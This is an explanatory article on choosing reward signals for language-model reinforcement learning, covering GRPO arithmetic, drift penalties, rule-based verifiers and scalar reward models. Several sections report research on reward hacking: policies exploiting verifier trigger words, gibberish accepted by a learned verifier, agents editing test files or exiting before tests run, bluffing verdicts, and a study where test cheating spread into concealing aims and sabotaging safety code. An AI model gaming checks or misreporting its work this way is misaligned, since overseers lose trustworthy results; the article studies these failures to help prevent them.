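# Choosing a reward signal for language model training: rule-based verifiers, generative judges and scalar reward models

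## How a reward trains a language model, and where the reward can come from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't need somebody to write a good answer first, only a way to tell good answers from bad ones once the model has produced them. The score is therefore critical, and it can come from a program that checks the answer, a second language model that assesses the answer in words, or a trained network that returns a single number.

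The model being trained is called the policy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps reinforcement learning onto text: the state is the prompt and everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. A rollout is one complete response or, for a model that uses tools, one complete run of actions. The reward signal is whatever assigns a number to a rollout for training. The number usually arrives only at the end, with no indication of which tokens, among possibly thousands, contributed to it.

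### From scores to updates

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, reduces the procedure to a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the policy towards the correct ones, and repeating over the same questions. The policy gives a probability to every token it writes, and therefore to every rollout. A training step changes the policy's weights so that well-scored rollouts become more probable and badly scored ones less so. Nobody shows the policy a better answer, so it learns only from answers that it already produces at least some of the time.

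A score means little without a comparison. A reward of 0.6 is good on a problem the policy usually fails and poor on one it usually solves. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each rollout with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper comparison under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and measures each one against the group. The result is the advantage:

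A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the rollout's reward. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so a correct answer that followed a pointless detour reinforces the detour too.

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three are right, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. Each right rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.77. If only one were right, its advantage would be about +2.65 and that of each wrong rollout about −0.38, so a right answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. Raising the reward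 for a right answer from 1 to 10 would leave every advantage unchanged.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation is exactly the factor that scales the update, so an evenly split group gives the strongest signal. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is below 1% on a problem the policy solves half the time and about 66% on one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples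 more. Dr. GRPO, another variant, still subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems.

The division also matters when choosing a reward signal. Suppose a scorer gives eight equally good essays scores between 0.70 and 0.72. Standardising stretches those differences until the advantages are about as large as in the mathematics example, so the policy trains on noise. A check that returned 1 for all eight essays would have produced no update.

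All of this concerns scores for whole responses, which are the subject here; process reward models, which score each reasoning step separately, also exist.

### The penalty for drift

Most recipes do not maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that training started from:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

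The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

There are two reasons to penalize drift from the starting model. First, the starting model has abilities that the reward does not measure, and unrestrained training can erode them. In *Tülu 3*, an openly published training recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems under a range of penalties. As they lowered the penalty coefficient β, the model drifted further and its average score over the whole evaluation suite typically fell, although in one set of runs the largest drift went with the highest average. Second, the reward itself may be wrong, and is more likely to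 be wrong on responses unlike those its makers had in mind. Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and training proxy reward models on its preferences. As a policy trained against a proxy drifted, its gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then fell.

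How much drift a reward can tolerate depends on the data used to train it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law for rewards learned from preferences, in which the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence allowed. Once K reaches log M, more drift adds no gain and risks harm. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a hundred thousand raises the attainable gain by only about 30%. The law fitted closely (R² of 97% to 99%) in their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

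Aouad and colleagues call a limit on drift the consensus remedy, but some training recipes weaken or omit the penalty that enforces it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, sets β at 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy can drift far over thousands of steps. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematical reasoning with tools, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty to encourage exploration. Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty gave no measurable improvement in gold score at a given amount of drift, which suggests that stopping early would have worked as well in their setting. A drift limit can delay the damage from a bad reward, but it doesn't improve the reward itself.

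### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an example from a run that used a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined.

Any imperfect score can lead to this, because training searches for high scores, and a response can score high either by being good or because the scorer makes a mistake. If all eight answers in the earlier example are wrong and the scorer accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. If the mistake was a fluke, later samples will tend to correct its effect. But if it has a pattern, such as a phrase or format that reliably causes the scorer to accept wrong answers, the next round of rollouts will contain more of it, and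 it will earn more reward.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy can put responses in the right order and still be hackable. Suppose three possible answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 1 on both scales. A policy that gives the best answer one time in five, and the worst answer otherwise, earns an average of 2 from the proxy but only 0.22 in true reward. If every mixture of answers counts as a possible policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the useless case where one of the two rewards is constant.

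The theorem shows that a bad policy with a high score exists, but not that training will find one. Skalse and colleagues also show that for a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The practical question is therefore how soon and how badly a given signal goes wrong under optimisation. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out a particular weakness of learned rewards. As the policy changes, it produces text ever further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model during the run on the policy's fresh outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

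### One response, three scores

In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The response lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time, and puts the total, 77, in a box at the end.

A rule-based verifier is a program that extracts the contents of the box, compares them with the stored answer, 77, and returns 1. It does not check the addition. A scalar reward model is a network that takes in the prompt and the response and outputs one number, say 2.4, without writing any text. It is typically trained on pairs of responses labeled with the preferred one, usually using the Bradley–Terry loss, so 2.4 is meaningful only relative to its scores for other responses. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. For example, it writes that the list of primes is complete, the running totals are correct and the final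 answer is right, then gives the response nine out of ten.

Small changes to the example show how the three differ. If the response had counted 1 as a prime and boxed 78, the verifier would return 0. The scalar model's score might barely change, since the layout and tone are the same, and the judge's verdict would depend on whether it redid the sum. If the response had reached 77 but written it in words outside the box, a strict verifier would reject a right answer, while the judge would probably accept it. If the prompt had asked for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, another of Lambert's examples, the verifier would have no stored answer to compare with the response, but the other two would work as before.

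In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a scalar reward model learns from human preferences and the policy then trains against it. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought this method to large language models at scale in 2022. Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024, describing it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. Lambert recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", and that "verifiable" is broader because a unit test can pass many different correct programs. OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made the approach prominent, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it. Researchers then also turned to tasks that no program can check, and to judges that could score them. Yang and colleagues now list language-model judges as a third source of reward,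 beside learned models and rules. They include evaluators trained to score against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task.

A common rule of thumb is to use rule-based verifiers where answers can be checked, generative judges where quality is nuanced, and scalar reward models where scoring must use little compute. The rule is plausible, but evidence could overturn any part of it. A program that can check an answer may still check it badly. A generative judge's fluent assessment may track quality no better than a scalar score does. The compute saved by a scalar reward model may not be worth it if the policy learns to exploit the scores.

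Testing the rule means comparing the signals on four properties. Coverage is the range of tasks a signal can score. Accuracy is how often its scores agree with a more trusted measure, such as expert judgement. Cost includes the computing time for each rollout and the labour of writing tests, collecting preferences or drafting criteria. The fourth property is how well accuracy survives training. A test on a fixed set of responses can't measure this, because the policy will later write responses outside that set. Measuring it requires a held-out evaluator, which is a more trusted measure that is never part of the reward, applied repeatedly as the policy changes. Codeforces scores served as the held-out evaluator for DeepSeek, which limited its preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

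## Rule-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier applies the same test to every response, takes little compute to run and needs no human preferences. However, it can only check a proxy for what the developer wants, such as whether a string matches or a test passes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the resulting errors. They concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

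### What the program checks

A verifier converts a final mathematics answer to a standard form before comparing it with the stored reference answer. It may then compare text, numbers within a tolerance, or algebraic expressions. A text comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and a checker that handles algebra may still not recognise 180 minutes as 3 hours. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, all mathematically identical to the reference answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

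For code, the verifier runs the policy's program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. It feeds the program each test's inputs, compares the results with the expected outputs and stops programs that run too long. The reward is either 1 for passing every test or the fraction of tests passed. Because tests cover only some inputs, wrong programs can pass. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Tests can also be too strict. When a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of its attempts were defective and rejected the reference solution.

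Format and length checks are even simpler. The program counts words, looks for a required heading or tries to parse the output as a data file. Such a check rarely errs, but a useless response can pass it, so it is normally combined with another reward. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes combining a length limit with a reward for correct answers. In alternating phases of training, a correct answer is rewarded only if it stays within a token budget. The budget applies only to problems that the policy already solves often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, this method shortened output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

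A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks that every step follows. The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the translation of the problem into Lean contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so a worthless proof passes. An audit of five Lean benchmarks in the same survey listed 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that deflate them.

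An agent, a model that acts through tools, may leave no answer to compare. The verifier then checks the state of the simulated computer after the agent stops, for example whether a file has the right contents or a repaired program passes its tests. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards the outcome with +1 or −1 and adds smaller rewards for intermediate stages. Programs check some of the stage conditions and a language model judges the rest. The method also penalises repeated and do-nothing commands, because an agent might satisfy the judge by rerunning the same test command several times.

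A verifier that checks only the final state gives the same reward however the agent reached it. In one benchmark of tool-using agents, 13 leading models exploited the grading scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. Hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

### Partial credit

A verifier can give partial credit. Kimi Team scores how well a model outlines an object in an image by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. If the true shape is a square of side 10 and the prediction is the same square shifted 5 to the right, the shapes share 50 of the 150 units of area they cover, so the score is 1/3. To score text read from an image, the verifier uses normalised edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to correct the text, relative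 to its length. If the model reads "invoice 2041" as "invoice 2014", correcting it takes two substitutions in twelve characters, so the score is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. For counting tasks, the reward depends on how far the count is from the true one.

Partial credit helps most on hard tasks, where every rollout in a group may be wrong but an overlap score still ranks near misses above wild guesses. However, an invoice number with two digits swapped still earns 0.83, even though it is useless to an accountant. Under GRPO, an exact reading keeps an advantage over a near miss as long as it scores higher. Rounding near misses up to full marks removes that advantage, which can have serious consequences, as an experiment described below shows.

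### The effect of random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, and nothing else about the response affects these chances. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The gap between them, which was 1 with a perfect verifier, is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2). The gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.75. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, a perfect verifier accepts 30% of answers, so the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.458, and the gap becomes 1/0.458 = 2.18. The imperfect verifier accepts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5% of answers, so the standard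 deviation is √(0.275 × 0.725), or 0.447, and the gap becomes 0.75/0.447 = 1.68. The policy still learns in the right direction, but the gap is about 23% smaller than with a perfect verifier.

Swapping the two error rates leaves the raw gap at 0.75, but the normalised gap falls further, to 1.52. Most answers here are wrong, so a given false-positive rate produces more reward errors than an equal false-negative rate. On a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, even the original verifier's 5% false-positive rate means that more than half of its rewards go to wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi summarise coding experiments by Rad and colleagues that fit this pattern. With a raw gap of 0.3, a policy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. At a raw gap of zero the policy learned nothing, and below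 zero it got worse.

Training can tolerate some random verifier errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and evaluated it on 90 other problems with the true tests. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts with a set probability during training. Up to a probability of 20%, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

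Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so at 20% it keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Errors that affect rollouts independently change the ranking within a group, and they lowered scores more. At an error rate of 10%, the best scores were 85% to 86% with independent errors, 89% with whole-group errors and 90% with no errors, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

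The experiments don't fully support the paper's title. With only 90 test problems, the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. More importantly, Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the verifier had no systematic errors, while real verifiers have many. When they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell.

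### Right answers that a checker rejects

Rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject many right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question. They had GPT-4o label the responses, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with human ones. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of the right answers. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

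In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started instead from the answers that a common checker rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in the Big-Math dataset four times, and the checker rejected 226,000 of the responses. Two language models then reviewed the rejected responses and agreed that 38.5% of them were right. A hand check of 200 responses from this group found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not of all right answers. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

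These errors discard some of the most useful training examples. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for 35%. On the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, even though GRPO reinforces such rare successes most.

One remedy is to have a language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. TinyV does this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6% longer. Huang and colleagues tried a similar hybrid with an off-the-shelf model of the same size. The trained policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer.

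Fine-tuning the second model to judge answers better made the result worse. On the responses that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. But after about 450 training steps, its rewards surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely better than with rules alone. The rewards from a different verifier, which judged answers without writing out any reasoning, continued to agree with GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

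### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested why some verifier errors are much worse than others. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a verifier can check exactly, and added one kind of error to the verifier at a time. The table gives the share of new problems that one model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved at the first attempt after training. Before training, it solved 20.6%.

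| Error added to the verifier | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

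The policy cannot learn to repeat random false positives, but it can learn to include a trigger word that always earns the reward. Responses containing the word spread until every rollout in a group earns 1, and learning then stops, regardless of how skilled the policy is. Rounding near misses up to full marks had the same effect, with almost every rollout earning the reward after about 50 steps.

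Whether the policy stalls or collapses depends on what else it writes when it uses the trigger. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly went on to work the sum properly. Responses with "python" contained code and an invented output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that an exact verifier would have given the responses containing a trigger. Common triggers led to a plateau when this average was positive and to collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly disappeared before they did harm. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier had no flaw.

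The verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how good the policy will be. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors than before but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to overshoot or undershoot systematically. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied verifiers based on language models. It found that one can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the policy already triggers each flaw by how often the verifier wrongly rewards it. The flaw with the highest product is exploited first. Exploitation took hold only on hard prompts. Developers can look for such flaws before training starts.

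Systematic false negatives did less damage, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. But false negatives can still hurt performance. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers at random, the model reached 80.0%, compared with 93.5% after the same number of steps with a perfect verifier.

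Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers in a simple task, and a policy cannot exploit every lasting flaw in a real verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of the original tests for the Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. The tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but this did not affect accuracy on held-out problems, and the errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Presumably the policy had no general way to write programs that were wrong only in cases the tests did not cover. Wrong reference answers fall between the planted triggers and these faulty tests. When researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced.

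Occasional access to an exact verifier helps. In the arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards can improve a model's math accuracy, although by the arithmetic above a reward unrelated to the answer should teach nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and rewards for format alone by 13.8. The later conference version of the paper reports a gain of 29.1 points from correct rewards. The effect depends heavily on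 the model, and Shao and colleagues note that the same rewards often fail on the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

They trace the gains to a detail of GRPO. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, from its value when the rollout was sampled. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so nothing stops the upward push. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but this clipping leaves a net push towards whatever the model already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a code-like style that often produces correct answers, so using that style more often raised its score.

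The gains reported in *Spurious Rewards* may instead have come from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random and inverted rewards and attributed the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the memory effect, identifying network layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

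*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It reports gains on other model families and with training data it considers uncontaminated, and it finds the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal. It argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's choices are, which can help a model that is already strong.

Although the dispute is still open, a higher score after training does not show that the verifier was any good unless a run with random rewards scores lower. This affects much of the evidence in this area, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

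### What a correct check leaves unrewarded

Even a perfect answer matcher gives a lucky guess, or two mistakes that cancel out, the same reward as a sound derivation. Gupta and Joshi cite an inductive logic task in which models had to find a general rule behind some labelled examples, but the verifier checked only the labels the rule produced. Models trained against it learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter verifier that also tested whether the rule still held when the examples were renamed prevented this.

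Rule-based verifiers also don't reward clarity, so a correct boxed answer earns 1 even if the explanation above it is unreadable. This is one reason Kimi Team uses generative judges in addition to verified rewards, to assess qualities such as relevance and the appropriate level of detail.

The most awkward omission in rule-based verifiers is that they don't check whether a model is honest about what it doesn't know. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always has the higher average score. The developer could reward "I don't know", but the verifier cannot check whether the model really doesn't know, so a model could collect that reward on every question.

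Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such payments go wrong. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and gives a verdict. It can call the function correct, which earns b without any check, or call it buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which earns r if the input really exposes a bug. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

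pr / b > 1

One of their code models produced valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts. If both verdicts earn a reward of 1, the ratio is 0.735 and training should teach the model to bluff. Raising r to 1.5 lifts the ratio to 1.10. The researchers tested the prediction on small models in seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics in which the model could say "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In the mathematics condition, "I don't know" is the unchecked claim, so rewarding it too highly makes the model stop answering.

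Just below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the model's honest attempts improve before bluffs replace them. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker on a logic task dipped and then recovered, ending with the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant cases. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four collapsed because better attempts received no more reward than bad ones.

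Rewarding honesty too much also fails. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. The best results came from starting with a large honesty reward and reducing it once the model's attempts had improved. On one logic task, a simple classifier could still recover the true answer from a collapsed model's internal activations, so the collapse was not simply a loss of the ability to tell the cases apart.

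### Cheating on the tests

In coding tasks, the policy can sometimes tamper with the verifier, for example by editing the test file or by making the program appear to succeed by exiting before the tests run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. A small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Cheating can also pass from one model to another. In a separate experiment, researchers first trained six models to imitate a set of solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then took up cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

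In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied whether this kind of cheating affects a model's behaviour in other situations. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious requests, concealed its aims and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Conventional safety training on chat prompts then improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

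Anthropic found three remedies that helped. One was to prevent cheating by closing the loopholes or penalising their use. Another was to broaden the safety training beyond chat. The third was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model then still cheated, but the misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on human text associates cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. The researchers had made cheating easier to learn than normal, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that an exploitable test suite can lead to misbehaviour outside coding tasks as well as wasted training on code.

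## Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model can score any text because it learns from examples of what people preferred instead of applying a written rule. It can therefore score responses to prompts that ask for a short story or advice, where a rule-based verifier has nothing to check. The model also learns mistakes, which a policy can exploit.

### How developers build and train one

Developers build a scalar reward model from a language model that is already trained. At each token, the network produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and an output layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to produce a single score. The score normally comes from the hidden state at the last token, after the network has processed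 the whole prompt and response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Scoring takes little compute because it requires only one pass through the network and generates no text.

The training data consists of pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

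P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Strengths must be positive, while a network's output can be any number, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing through by e^(r_A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

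loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 27% and the loss 1.31.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.27 in the example and 0.73 with the labels reversed. If the model already orders a pair correctly by five points, the magnitude is below 0.01. Training is therefore driven mostly by pairs that the model scores closely or orders wrongly. But the loss treats a mislabelled pair that the model orders correctly as a model error, so wrong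 labels produce the largest gradients where the model is most clearly right.

Researchers have tried many changes to this loss, but Lambert reports that none has become standard. Meta added a margin for Llama 2, which required a larger score gap when annotators strongly preferred one response, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving up to 36 pairs per prompt. Shuffling those pairs into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

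### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Add a constant c to every score for a prompt, and the loss becomes

−log σ((r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c)) = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns only from the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the loss. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the annotator's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 1 on another. Within a prompt, a one-point lead always corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response.

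The constant doesn't affect GRPO, which compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. Training goes wrong if it compares rollouts across prompts. Suppose a batch contains two responses to prompt A, scored 1.2 and 0.2, and two to prompt B, scored 5.2 and 4.2. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score, so the better response to each prompt has an advantage of +0.5 before scaling. If training instead subtracted the batch average of 2.7, both responses to A would have negative advantages and both responses to B would have positive ones, so the policy would learn to avoid its better answer to A and repeat its worse answer to B.

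PPO's value network can remove the offset by learning to predict each prompt's typical score, but until then the offset adds noise. The offset also makes fixed thresholds unreliable, since a rule that keeps every response scoring above 2 may keep bad answers to some prompts and discard good answers to others.

### What current models achieve

By late 2024, open scalar models had largely stopped improving, although their scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, kept rising. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently rise. Of the top 20 models, 16 derived from the same base model or used very similar training data.

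Their own models, from the Chinese developer Skywork AI, use the plain Bradley–Terry loss and no more than 8 billion parameters. What changed was the data. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after a two-stage clean-up:

- In the first stage, human annotators labelled a core set, using search engines to check facts and running code to check programs. Language models labelled further pairs after seeing similar pairs that humans had labelled. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and collected more pairs like those. This produced about a million pairs.
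- The second stage used no human labour. Where the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the label stood, and where it disagreed, language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as another filter.

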